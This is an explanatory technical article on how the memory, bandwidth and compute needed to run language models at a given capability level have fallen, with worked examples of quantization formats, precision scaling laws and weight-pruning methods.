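# How fast the hardware needed for a given level of AI capability is shrinking

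## What it takes to run a model, and what "the same capability" means

The hardware footprint of an AI model is the memory, memory bandwidth and computing power needed to run it at a usable speed. For a given level of performance, this footprint has shrunk quickly. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, had about 1.8 trillion parameters according to public estimates that OpenAI has not confirmed, far too many for any single chip to hold. Gemma 2 27B, which Google released in June 2024, has 27 billion. It scores slightly above the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on LM Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote between answers, according to data from the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch also estimates that when a frontier model sets a new score, a model that runs on one gaming graphics card usually matches it 6 to 12 months later.

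Better chips explain some of this. The memory on Nvidia's top gaming card grew by a third in one generation, from 24 GB (the RTX 4090) to 32 GB (the RTX 5090). But the models have changed far more than the cards. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *On-Device LLMs in 2026* summarises a similar argument about phones by Vikas Chandra and Raghuraman Krishnamoorthi. They argue that new ways of building, training, compressing and deploying models brought bigger advances than faster chips did.

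### Parameters, tokens and bits

A large language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure for calculating with them. Training sets the numbers, and they normally don't change afterward. Text goes in and comes out as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Running the trained model is called inference. The procedure takes all the tokens so far, computes a likely next token, adds it to the end, and repeats.

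The memory a model takes up depends on how many bits store each parameter. At 16 bits, or two bytes, Meta's Llama 3 70B takes up 140 GB and OpenAI's older GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, takes up 350 GB, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026). Compressed formats use fewer bits, but groups of weights then share scale factors, which record how large the values in the group are. "Bits per weight" is the average with these extra numbers included, so a "4-bit" model takes slightly more than 4 bits per weight. Epoch's typical figure is 0.54 bytes, or 4.3 bits, per weight.

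Quantization means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits, either by rounding them after training or by accounting for the rounding during training. Pruning removes individual weights or whole parts from a trained model. Distillation trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so its active parameter count is smaller than its total. Mixtral 8×7B, for instance, has 46.7 billion parameters and uses 12.9 billion for each token.

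### Memory: whether the model fits

A graphics card (GPU) has its own fast memory, called VRAM, and must hold the whole model there to run it at full speed. The weights usually take most of the space. The rest goes mainly to the KV cache, the working memory a model keeps about the text so far. In each of its layers, the model computes two sets of numbers for every token, "keys" and "values", and it needs them again for every token that follows. Storing them saves computing them afresh each time. Patel and Singh give the size of the cache for a single conversation, which in words is:

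cache size = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, each with 8 key-value heads. For every token, each head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each. At two bytes per number, this adds up to about 131 kB per token. A text of 4,096 tokens therefore needs 537 MB, and one of 128,000 needs about 17 GB, more than the 16 GB that the model's weights take at 16 bits.

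Epoch AI uses a simple sum to work out the largest model a card can run:

memory needed = weights + KV cache + overhead

Epoch converts a 24 GB card's memory to binary units, which gives about 22.4 GiB. It assumes 4-bit weights at 0.54 bytes each, a 6.6 GiB cache for a text of about 8,000 tokens at one byte per number, and 2 GiB for the software that runs the card. A model with 27 billion parameters needs 13.6 GiB for its weights, which brings the total to 22.2 GiB and fills the card. By the same calculation, a 32 GB card has room for slightly over 40 billion parameters.

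| | 24 GB card (RTX 4090) | 32 GB card (RTX 5090) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 22.4 GiB | 29.8 GiB |
| KV cache | 6.6 GiB | 6.6 GiB |
| Overhead | 2.0 GiB | 2.0 GiB |
| Left for weights | 13.8 GiB | 21.2 GiB |
| Parameters that fit at 0.54 bytes each | 27 billion | 42 billion (Epoch rounds to 40) |

Quantization greatly affects how large a model a card can run. At two bytes per weight, with everything else unchanged, the 24 GB card could run models of up to about 7 billion parameters.

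These ceilings are approximate, mainly because the size of the cache varies. Epoch's allowance of 6.6 GiB is more than current designs tend to need. The Llama, Mistral and Gemma families now use grouped-query attention, in which several parts of the model share one set of keys and values. By Patel and Singh's formula, a 70-billion-parameter Llama with this feature needs only about 1.3 GB for the text length and precision that Epoch assumes. With a cache of that size, the 24 GB card has room for about 38 billion parameters. Long chains of reasoning lower the ceiling, because the cache grows with every token. Epoch also notes that people can run models above its ceilings by keeping some weights outside the card or by using fewer than 4 bits, usually with some loss of speed or quality.

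### Bandwidth: how fast the model produces text

A model that fits may still be too slow to be useful. To produce one token, the chip has to fetch every active weight from memory, and it does very little with each: one multiplication and one addition. It then has to fetch them all again for the next token. Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that the chip can fetch, therefore sets a limit:

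tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

The bytes read per token are the weights plus the current contents of the KV cache. *RooflineBench* (2026), a method for testing models on local devices, counts them the same way.

The RTX 5090, a high-end card, has a memory bandwidth of up to 1.8 TB per second (Knoop and Holtmann, 2026, *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*). A 27-billion-parameter model at 0.54 bytes per weight takes up 14.6 GB, so that bandwidth limits the card to about 123 tokens per second. If the cache fills Epoch's whole allowance, the limit drops to about 83, which is still much faster than anyone reads.

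A phone has around a thirtieth of that bandwidth. Cai, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?*, tested four recent Android phones and measured 57 to 60 GB per second for the main processor and the graphics unit. An 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits is 4.3 GB, so these phones can generate at most 13 or 14 tokens per second. Xin, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference in the Shadows*, ran a model of this size on a OnePlus 13 while other apps were in use. It took about 10.3 seconds for 128 tokens, or 12.5 per second, which is close to the limit. The 27-billion-parameter model would generate about 4 tokens per second at best, even on a phone with enough memory for it.

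Some devices fall further short of this limit. *LazyWeights* (2026), which tests compressed models on small computer boards, reports that its software used only 40 to 64 per cent of the available bandwidth on Nvidia's Orin Nano Super. On another board, the Nano, arithmetic was the bottleneck, so shrinking the weights saved little time. If a model does not fit in memory, the device also spends time fetching the missing part from storage, which is much slower than memory.

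The limit applies to each pass over the weights, so getting more than one token from a pass is a way around it. In speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in a single pass. Xin and colleagues got nearly 20 tokens per second from the same phone this way. Data centres also gain by serving many users at once, since one reading of the weights produces a token for each user, but someone running a model alone at home has no other users to share the pass with.

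Mixture-of-experts models also loosen the limit, because the chip reads only some of their weights for each token. At 4 bits, Mixtral 8×7B fills about 25 GB of memory, but the chip reads only about 7 GB of weights per token. It needs as much memory as a 47-billion-parameter model but runs nearly as fast as a 13-billion-parameter one.

### Computing power: how long a prompt takes

When a model reads a prompt, all the tokens are available from the start, so the chip can fetch each weight once and use it for all of them. With a 512-token prompt, the chip does 512 times as much arithmetic per fetch as when the model generates text, so arithmetic becomes the bottleneck.

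Cai and colleagues put recent phone graphics units at around 4 trillion operations per second. With memory bandwidth of 60 GB per second, that allows about 67 operations for every byte fetched. Generating text with 4-bit weights takes only 3.7 operations per byte, so most of the unit's computing power goes unused. A prompt of about 18 tokens is enough to bring computing power and bandwidth into balance, and the speed of processing anything much longer depends on computing power. This crossover point differs between chips. *SPAD* (2025), a proposal for specialised data-centre chips, finds that on a simulated H100, Nvidia's data-centre GPU, bandwidth still matters a good deal for prompts as short as 64 tokens and becomes more important again for very long ones.

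Cai and colleagues ran two programs on a phone's neural processing unit (NPU), a part of the chip built for AI arithmetic. GENIE used the NPU's fast matrix hardware, while llama.cpp did not. GENIE processed prompts at 1,464 tokens per second, compared with 115 for llama.cpp, but both generated text at about 23 tokens per second.

Users notice computing power in how long they wait for the first word of an answer. Knoop and Holtmann sent prompts of about 8,000 tokens to an 8-billion-parameter model, up to eight requests at a time. The wait was 0.45 seconds on an RTX 5090 and 9.7 seconds on the much cheaper RTX 5060 Ti. The longer wait is a minor nuisance in a short chat but a serious one for a program that feeds the model a long document at every step.

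### Two meanings of "the same capability"

People who say that a capability now needs less hardware may mean that someone has compressed an existing model and it still works about as well, or that someone has trained a new, smaller model that matches an old model's score. The evidence and the limits are different for each.

The natural baseline for a compressed model is the same model before compression. Knoop and Holtmann tested Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, at 16 bits and in a 4-bit format. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.3 to 75.1 per cent. Google's Gemma 3 12B fell further, from 62.0 to 58.0. They declined to rank the models against each other, since differences in training would muddy the comparison. Compression also takes little compute. Patel and Singh note that GPTQ, a widely used quantization method, can process a 175-billion-parameter model in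 a few GPU-hours. But the savings are limited, because going from 16 bits to 4.3 makes the weights only 3.7 times smaller and every further bit is harder to remove.

A new model has no such fixed minimum. Its developer can use better data, a better design or a stronger teacher, and can pay for a full training run. Distillation also counts as making a new model, even though it starts from an existing one, because the student is itself trained. It is hard to decide, though, when a new model matches an older one. Microsoft's Phi-4, with about 15 billion parameters, scores 57.5 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, while the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 31. On LM Arena, Phi-4 is behind, with 1,258 points to GPT-4's 1,275. Whether a 15-billion-parameter model had caught up with GPT-4 by the end of 2024 therefore depends on the measure used.

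Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer than the lag measured on benchmarks. This is less of a problem for tests that compare a model before and after compression, because any such tuning raises both scores.

The two kinds of progress multiply. At 16 bits, 1.8 trillion parameters would fill 3,600 GB, while Gemma 2 27B at 4 bits fills 14.6 GB, about 250 times less. Having fewer parameters accounts for a factor of 67, and quantization for the remaining 3.7. The factor of 67 is uncertain because it depends on the unconfirmed size of GPT-4, which was reportedly a mixture-of-experts model and so would have used only some of its parameters for each token. The combined figure also assumes that the 4-bit copy of Gemma keeps its lead on LM Arena, which was only 11 points. The losses that Knoop and Holtmann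 measured are a reason to check that assumption before relying on it.

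## Quantization experiments: how few bits a weight needs

A 16-bit weight can take about 65,000 different values, a 4-bit weight 16, and a 1-bit weight two. Rounding weights to as few as about 4 bits does little harm to a model's performance. Below that, rounding a finished model tends to do serious damage, and developers get better results by accounting for the rounding during training.

### Quantizing eight weights by hand

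A simple 4-bit scheme stores each weight in a model as a code, a whole number from −7 to 7. For a group of eight weights, the largest of which is 0.70, the scale is the largest weight divided by the largest code, or 0.70 ÷ 7 = 0.1. The computer divides each weight by the scale and rounds the result to the nearest whole number to get its code. When the model runs, the chip multiplies each code by the scale.

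| Original weight | 0.70 | −0.42 | 0.13 | −0.08 | 0.31 | −0.56 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by 0.1 | 7.0 | −4.2 | 1.3 | −0.8 | 3.1 | −5.6 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Stored code | 7 | −4 | 1 | −1 | 3 | −6 | 2 | 0 |
| Restored weight | 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Error | 0 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The average error is 0.025, about 8 per cent of the average size of the weights. The codes take 32 bits and the scale takes 16, so this small group needs 6 bits per weight. Real formats share each scale among more weights. *1-Bit Wonder* (Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses blocks of 64, so the scale adds only a quarter of a bit per weight.

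With 2 bits, the same scheme has only the codes −1, 0 and 1. The scale becomes 0.7, five of the eight weights become zero, and the average error rises sixfold to 0.15. To avoid this at 2 bits and below, Maskey and colleagues use the average size of the weights as the scale. In this example that is 0.31, so only three weights become zero, but the weight of 0.70 is stored as 0.31.

### Outliers

Replacing the 0.70 with an outlier of 2.8 raises the 4-bit scale to 0.4. The other seven weights then all round to −1, 0 or 1, only three of the format's fifteen codes, and the average error more than triples, to 0.085. Giving each small block of weights its own scale confines this increase to the outlier's block. Most well-known quantization methods add more sophisticated techniques.

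GPTQ, which Elias Frantar and colleagues introduced in 2022, adjusts later weights to compensate for the rounding errors in earlier ones. Suppose the weights −0.56 and 0.24 always receive the same input, so that only their sum, −0.32, matters. Rounding each to the nearest tenth gives −0.6 and 0.2, which add up to −0.4. GPTQ would also round the first weight to −0.6, which is 0.04 too low, but would then add 0.04 to the second, making it 0.28, before rounding it to 0.3. The sum is now −0.3, so its error falls from 0.08 to 0.02, even though 0.3 is a worse match for 0.24 than 0.2 was. Real inputs are only partly correlated, so GPTQ runs sample text through the model to work out how large each correction should be.

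AWQ, short for activation-aware weight quantization, better protects the weights that matter most. Some activations, the values that pass from one layer of a model to the next, are consistently large, and errors in the weights that multiply them do more harm. AWQ enlarges those weights before rounding and shrinks their inputs to match. In the first example, 0.24 rounded to 0.2, an error of 0.04. Doubled to 0.48, the weight rounds to 0.5. Halving the input makes this equivalent to a weight of 0.25, so the error falls to 0.01.

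Rotation methods, such as the 2024 method QuaRot, spread an outlier over its neighbours. Rotating the pair 2.8 and 0.04 by 45 degrees gives roughly 2.01 and 1.95, so the largest value falls by more than a quarter. Over 64 weights, an outlier of 2.8 can be spread so that it contributes only 0.35 to each. The model applies the same rotation to the inputs, so without rounding the results would be the same as without rotation.

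### The 4-bit formats that chips support

Recent chips can calculate directly with 4-bit floating-point numbers. In the two main formats, MXFP4 and NVFP4, each 4-bit code stands for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign. These levels are closer together near zero, where most weights are. MXFP4 gives each block of 32 weights a shared power-of-two scale, bringing the total to 4.25 bits per weight. NVFP4, which Nvidia's Blackwell chips support, uses blocks of 16 with finer 8-bit scales, for a total of about 4.5 bits per weight.

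Scales restricted to powers of two can fit a block's weights badly. Under the standard MXFP4 rule, a block whose largest weight is 0.99 gets a scale of 0.125. The largest code is 6, so the format can't represent anything above 0.75 in that block. *MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (2026) tested another rule for choosing the scale, Midmax, which improved accuracy in 67 per cent of the configurations tested.

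The best method also depends on the format. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025) reports that rotation improves MXFP4 but makes NVFP4 worse when combined with plain rounding. Large models quantized to either format with an adapted version of GPTQ kept up to 98 or 99 per cent of their 16-bit accuracy. *MXFP4 for LLM Inference* found that neither format was consistently better across six models. GPTQ with rotation inside each block was a good starting point for MXFP4, while NVFP4 more often did best with another method, Qronos, and gained less from rotation.

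These tests often round the activations as well as the weights, which makes the task harder. *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models under Microscaling Floating Point Formats* (2026) found no loss of accuracy when both were at 8 bits, but a noticeable loss when either was at 4 bits. Keeping the activations slightly more precise helps a lot. In *MXFP4 for LLM Inference*, Llama 3.1 8B with 4-bit weights and 6-bit activations matched or beat the 16-bit model on all three tasks tested.

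In tests by Knoop and Holtmann, rounding the activations as well as the weights made models faster but less accurate. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Gemma 3 12B scored 82.5 per cent at 16 bits, 82.0 with AWQ, which left the activations at 16 bits, and 78.9 with NVFP4 for both weights and activations. On an RTX 5090 handling eight requests at once, Qwen3-8B produced 260 tokens per second at 16 bits, 314 with only the weights at 4 bits, and 411 with NVFP4. People who only need a model to fit on their graphics card can therefore keep the activations at 16 bits and lose less quality.

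### Training a model to tolerate rounding

Quantization-aware training (QAT) lets a model adapt to rounding during training. The computer keeps a precise copy of each weight. At every training step, it runs the model with rounded weights, measures the prediction error and uses it to correct the precise copy. Rounding has no useful slope for calculating these corrections, so the method treats rounding as if it left the weights unchanged. Over many steps, the weights settle at values where rounding does less harm. When training ends, the developer discards the precise copy and releases the rounded one.

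QAT costs far more than quantizing a finished model, because it is a form of training. It also makes the corrections less accurate, so developers usually train normally first and switch to QAT later. Earlier work had suggested spending about 10 per cent of training on it. Dremov, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Quantization-Aware Training*, ran 757 QAT experiments at Apple and found that the best share grows with the length of training. Their fitted rule is

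best QAT share = e^(−6.73 / ln S)

where S is the number of training tokens divided by the size of the quantized weights in bytes. By this rule, a 4-bit model with one billion parameters should spend about 16 per cent of a 20-billion-token run on QAT, and about 41 per cent of a run of a trillion tokens. The rule misses the best share by 9 percentage points on average, so it is a rough guide. The choice matters most at very few bits. At 1 bit, the best split could reach the same quality as a fixed 10 per cent with only about half the training.

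### Models released in 4 bits

Some developers now quantize their models themselves. According to Knoop and Holtmann, OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b only in MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format. Its roughly 20 billion parameters would take up 40 GB at 16 bits, more than any gaming card holds, but OpenAI aimed the model at devices with 16 GB. *LiftQuant* (2026), which introduces a compression method, also lists the larger gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 as native MXFP4 models. Maskey and colleagues describe Moonshot's format as 4-bit integers instead.

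*LiftQuant* also describes the performance of these models as indistinguishable from that of 16-bit versions. Outsiders can't check this for gpt-oss-20b because OpenAI published no 16-bit version. Knoop and Holtmann left the model out of their quality tests partly for this reason.

### Scaling laws for precision

Researchers have tried to reduce the effect of precision to a formula. The starting point is Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, who trained 465 small language models at precisions from 3 to 16 bits. They measured the loss, a number that shows how badly a model predicts the next token. Lower is better. For models trained with quantized weights, they fitted:

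loss = A / (effective parameters)^α + B / (training tokens)^β + E

effective parameters = parameters × (1 − e^(−bits/γ))

A, B, E, α, β and γ are constants fitted to the experiments. In this formula, using fewer bits has the same effect as having fewer parameters. The first few bits make a big difference and later ones add little, so 16 bits are hardly better than 8.

For models quantized after training, the formula has an extra term:

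extra loss = C × (tokens^0.51 / parameters^0.34) × e^(−bits/0.59)

Removing one bit from each weight multiplies the extra loss from quantizing a trained model by about 5.4. Training on ten times as much data multiplies it by about 3.2, while doubling the number of parameters cuts it by a fifth. Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern with GPTQ, AWQ and plain rounding. They suggest that training on more data packs more information into each weight, so changing the weight does more harm.

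This is a problem for small models that people run at home, because developers train them on enormous amounts of text. The usual rule for getting the most out of a training budget is about 20 tokens per parameter, but Llama 3 8B got about 2,000. By the formula, that hundredfold increase makes the extra loss about ten times larger, which takes about 1.4 more bits per weight to offset. Past a certain point, more training makes the quantized model worse, because the extra loss grows faster than the original model improves. Each additional bit raises that point about fivefold, so the problem is unlikely to arise at 8 bits. For models trained on far more than 1,000 tokens per parameter, Kumar and colleagues expect the problem to become noticeable around 5 bits and to dominate below that.

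Their evidence comes from very small models, though. The main experiments used models with 30 to 220 million parameters, trained on at most 26 billion tokens, with checks on models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers warn that the exact constants are unlikely to carry over to other models.

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, challenge the explanation. They quantized hundreds of intermediate versions of open models with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. In SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, the damage from 4-bit rounding rose early and then stayed roughly level through about 10 trillion tokens. It rose sharply only at the end, when the developers reduced the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights.

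They then trained their own models to separate the two causes. Quantization did about the same damage to a 160-million-parameter model whether its learning rate fell after 12 billion tokens or after 100 billion. They also repeated Kumar and colleagues' experiment at two model sizes. With the original schedule, in which the learning rate falls gradually throughout training, more data again meant more damage. When they held the rate steady and lowered it only at the end, the damage stopped growing with more data in the 160-million-parameter model and grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter one.

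Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues think a falling learning rate leaves the model in a narrow valley, where even small changes to the weights raise the loss sharply. Their measurements of the loss around the trained weights fit this. Higher learning rates and averaging the weights from several points in training both led to flatter valleys and less damage from quantization. At 3 bits, an averaged model beat every version trained with a falling rate.

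So the data penalty is probably smaller than Kumar and colleagues estimated, and developers can reduce it. It may not disappear, since it persisted in the smaller of the two models. QAT doesn't remove it entirely either. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) found that the gap between 16-bit models and models trained with 4-bit weights and activations widens with more data. Dremov and colleagues also list longer training as one factor that makes a model harder to quantize. There is little dispute that using few bits harms larger models less.

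### From 8 bits down to 1

At 8 bits per weight the loss of accuracy is negligible, and at 4 bits it is usually small, especially in large models. At 3 bits, small models can lose much of their accuracy. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) tested whether models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters could make up for heavy compression by answering multiple-choice questions twice, with the options in a different order, and averaging the results. With two answers at 3 bits, the models scored 25 and 41 percentage points lower than with one answer at 6 bits, which takes a similar amount of computation. With two answers at 4 bits, they scored 8 and 2 points lower than with one answer at 8 bits.

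Better methods extend the range of usable bit widths. *LiftQuant* compressed models with 3 to 70 billion parameters to various sizes, including fractional numbers of bits per weight. A large model compressed below 4 bits did about as well as a smaller model taking up the same memory would in a hypothetical lossless 4-bit format. The method can therefore fit a model to a particular device, but using it to go below 4 bits brings little or no gain in quality for a given amount of memory.

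*ParetoQ* (2025) used QAT to train models at five precisions from 1 to 4 bits. On an ordinary processor, the 2-bit models were consistently more accurate than 4-bit models that ran at the same speed.

Maskey and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They trained three models with the same recipe, each with about 7.8 GB of weights: 4 billion parameters at 16 bits, 12 billion at 4 bits, and 31 billion at 1 bit. The 4-bit and 1-bit models used QAT with a format that places its levels where the weights cluster, instead of spacing them evenly. Their weights took 4.25 and 1.25 bits each, including the scales. The tables that convert tokens into numbers and back stayed at 16 bits, which is largely why the 1-bit model has 31 billion parameters rather than 50 billion.

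| | 4B at 16 bits | 12B at 4 bits | 31B at 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 33.2 | 50.9 | 51.6 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 27.9 | 48.5 | 45.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.8 | 15.2 | 18.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 51.2 | 63.5 | 62.7 |
| Tokens per second, one user | 88.8 | 79.3 | 60.7 |

Both quantized models beat the 16-bit one on all twelve benchmarks, often by a wide margin. Their scores were much closer to each other. The 1-bit model did better on nine of the twelve, but it was slower and did worse on maths and following instructions.

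This is roughly what the scaling law predicts. Maskey and colleagues fitted the formula for effective parameters to their own experiments and got a γ of 3.32. With that value, the 16-bit, 4-bit and 1-bit models have about 4.0, 8.7 and 9.7 billion effective parameters. Going from 16 bits to 4 more than doubles the figure, but going from 4 bits to 1 adds only about 12 per cent.

The three models take up the same amount of memory, but training the 31-billion-parameter one takes nearly eight times as much computation as training the smallest on the same text. All three were lightly trained by current standards, on about 150 billion tokens, which is fewer than five per parameter for the largest. The 16-bit model's MMLU score is not far above the 25 per cent that guessing would give. It is uncertain whether the 1-bit model would keep its narrow lead after trillions of tokens. The scaling law of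 Dremov and colleagues offers some evidence that it would, since it predicts that the best number of bits for a fixed amount of memory falls as the training budget grows, but they tested only models of up to 2.2 billion parameters.

Kumar and colleagues had concluded that 7 or 8 bits was best, but they were looking for the lowest loss from a fixed amount of training computation, and they quantized the activations and KV cache as well as the weights. The equal-memory comparison is more relevant to someone whose main constraint is the memory on a graphics card.

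Very low precision also saves less time than memory. In theory, reading 1.25 bits per weight instead of 16 should make text generation 12.8 times faster. Maskey and colleagues measured a 7.6-times speedup for a single large multiplication, but only 2.8 times for a whole 4-billion-parameter model. Unpacking the compressed weights takes time, and other parts of the calculation don't shrink. When 256 requests shared each reading of the weights, there was no speedup. People running a model alone therefore benefit more than data centres do.

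### The KV cache

Quantization can also shrink the KV cache. For a text of 128,000 tokens, Llama 3 8B's cache shrinks from 17 GB to 8.4 GB at 8 bits and 4.2 GB at 4 bits. Knoop and Holtmann cite tests in which an 8-bit cache preserved more than 99 per cent of accuracy on standard benchmarks. Using an 8-bit cache, they could process texts of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens on 16 GB cards that otherwise had room only for shorter ones.

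Quantizing the cache below 8 bits is riskier. Kumar and colleagues varied the cache's precision during training and found that it made little difference until about 4 or 5 bits, where quality began to fall quickly. Training often failed with a 3-bit cache, a problem that 3-bit weights didn't cause. Quantizing the cache only after training might have different effects. Still, 8 bits is safer, and Epoch AI's estimates of what fits on a gaming card already assume an 8-bit cache. Moving to 4 bits would at most halve the cache's memory use again.

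### A gain that can be made only once

Going from 4.25 bits per weight to 1.25 would save a further factor of 3.4, on top of the nearly fourfold saving from 4-bit weights. Almost no further saving is possible after that, because a format that stores every weight separately needs at least one bit for each. The total reduction from 16 bits to 1.25 is a factor of 12.8, or fewer than four halvings.

The useful gain is smaller still, because each weight does less work when it has fewer bits. The fit by Maskey and colleagues makes it possible to estimate how many effective parameters fit into the same memory:

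| Bits per weight | Effective share of the parameters | Effective parameters in the same memory, compared with 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 99% | 1.0 times |
| 8.25 | 92% | 1.8 times |
| 4.25 | 72% | 2.7 times |
| 2.25 | 49% | 3.5 times |
| 1.25 | 31% | 4.0 times |

Even as the number of bits approaches zero, the formula gives at most about 4.9 times the effective parameters of 16-bit weights. The exact limit is uncertain, since the fit comes from models with 0.8 to 3.9 billion parameters and a different format would give a different number. But the table suggests that 4-bit weights already achieve more than half of the gain possible from quantization, and that going from 4 bits to 1.25 would multiply effective parameters by about another 1.5.

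Part of the gain from quantization has therefore already been made. gpt-oss-20b is released as a 4-bit model, so making it four times smaller again would mean going to about 1 bit per weight. For the memory needed for a given level of performance to keep falling every year, most of the reduction will have to come from models with fewer parameters.

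## Pruning experiments: accuracy kept and speed gained

One way to get a model with fewer parameters is to prune an existing one. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero anywhere in the model. Semi-structured pruning does the same within a fixed pattern, usually 2:4, which keeps at most two of every four neighbouring weights. Structured pruning removes whole attention heads, channels (rows or columns of a weight matrix) or layers, and leaves an ordinary but smaller model. The more freely a method can choose which weights to remove, the less accuracy the model loses, but the harder it is to save memory or time by removing them.

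### Choosing which weights to remove

The simplest rule, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero. But a small weight can matter a lot if it multiplies a large input. Wanda, a method from *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023), therefore scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of its input in sample text, then removes the weights with the lowest scores.

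The table applies both rules to the eight weights from the quantization example. The inputs to the 0.13 weight are assumed to be four times as large as the inputs to the other weights.

| Weight | 0.70 | −0.42 | 0.13 | −0.08 | 0.31 | −0.56 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda score | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Magnitude, half removed | keep | keep | – | – | keep | keep | – | – |
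| Wanda, half removed | keep | keep | keep | – | – | keep | – | – |
| Wanda, 2:4 | keep | – | keep | – | keep | keep | – | – |

The 2:4 pattern allows Wanda to keep only two weights in each group of four. Wanda has to drop the weight −0.42 because two others in its group have higher scores, but it keeps 0.31 in another group, even though that weight matters less.

SparseGPT also changes the surviving weights to make up for the deleted ones, much as GPTQ does for rounding errors. If −0.56 and 0.24 always receive the same input, SparseGPT can delete 0.24 and change −0.56 to −0.32 without affecting the output at all. It prefers to remove weights that are easy to replace in this way:

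error from removing a weight = weight² / (the weight's diagonal entry in H⁻¹)

The matrix H describes how the layer's inputs vary together in sample text. The more predictable an input is from the others, the larger its entry in H⁻¹ and the smaller the error. *SparseGPT* (2023) reports removing 50 to 60 per cent of the weights from two models with about 175 billion parameters, in under 4.5 hours each, with little loss of accuracy and no retraining.

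Newer methods refine these scores. *Wanda++* (2025) adds gradients, which measure how much a small change in a weight affects the output of the surrounding part of the model.

### How much accuracy survives

Pruning researchers usually report perplexity, which expresses the loss on a more intuitive scale. A perplexity of 6 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among six equally likely ones. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models with Moderately Unstructured Sparse Weight*, give these results for a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, using Wanda and a later method called RIA:

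| Weights removed | Wanda | RIA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 5.47 |
| 50%, anywhere | 7.79 | 6.88 |
| 50%, in the 2:4 pattern | 11.6 | 11.3 |
| 60%, anywhere | 15.3 | 10.4 |
| 70%, anywhere | 214.9 | 68.8 |

Without retraining, the practical limit is therefore to prune about half the weights of a model this size, and the 2:4 pattern does considerably more damage than choosing freely which weights to remove.

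Perplexity also understates the damage pruning does. Wanda does about as well as SparseGPT on perplexity, but Lee, Hwang and Rajbhandari (2026), in *SpenseGPT*, found a large gap between them on Qwen3-32B, a newer model that reasons at length before answering. They applied the 2:4 pattern only to the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the weights. The average score on four hard tests of maths, science, programming and following instructions fell from 71.7 to 60.3 with SparseGPT, to 19.0 with Wanda, and to 24.2 with HyperPrune, a 2026 method that trains a second network to choose which weights to remove.

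Pruning fewer weights preserves much more accuracy. Lee and colleagues pruned half of each feed-forward matrix to 2:4 and left the other half whole, which removes a quarter of the weights. The average score was 70.8, less than a point below the original. This result depended on SparseGPT's corrections. SparseGPT works through a matrix from left to right and can adjust only the columns it hasn't reached yet. When the researchers left the unpruned columns scattered through the matrix instead of moving them to the right-hand end, the score was 28.5.

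### Why removing half the weights does not halve memory or time

A computer that stores only the weights left after pruning must also record their positions. Suppose four of eight 16-bit weights are zero. Storing all eight takes 128 bits, and storing only the nonzero weights takes 64. A common format adds a 16-bit column number for each nonzero weight, which brings the total back to 128. *MACKO* (Macko and Boža, 2025) instead uses 4 bits per nonzero weight to store its distance from the previous one. A bitmask uses one bit per position to mark whether a weight is there, or 8 bits in this example. The 2:4 pattern also needs 8 bits, two for each nonzero weight.

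| Bits needed for eight weights, half of them zero | 16-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| Store all eight | 128 | 32 |
| Survivors and 16-bit column numbers | 128 | 80 |
| Survivors and 4-bit distances | 80 | 32 |
| Survivors and a bitmask, or 2:4 | 72 | 24 |

The data recording the positions of the remaining weights takes up the same space however few bits each weight uses, so pruning saves a smaller share of memory in a quantized model. At 4 bits per weight, deleting half the weights saves at most a quarter of the memory.

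Pruning saves memory more easily than time. A chip takes as long to multiply by zero as by any other number, so zeros left in place don't make it faster. To skip them, the software has to decode the positions of the remaining weights and collect the matching inputs from irregular places. This suits GPUs poorly, because their fastest parts, the tensor cores, are built for regular blocks. *Unified Static-Dynamic Pruning for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) notes that this overhead often outweighs the savings at around 50 per cent sparsity (the share of weights that are zero). Nvidia designed the 2:4 pattern to avoid the problem. Since the Ampere generation, its tensor cores can read two remaining weights with their positions, pick out the two matching inputs and skip the rest, which makes them up to twice as fast.

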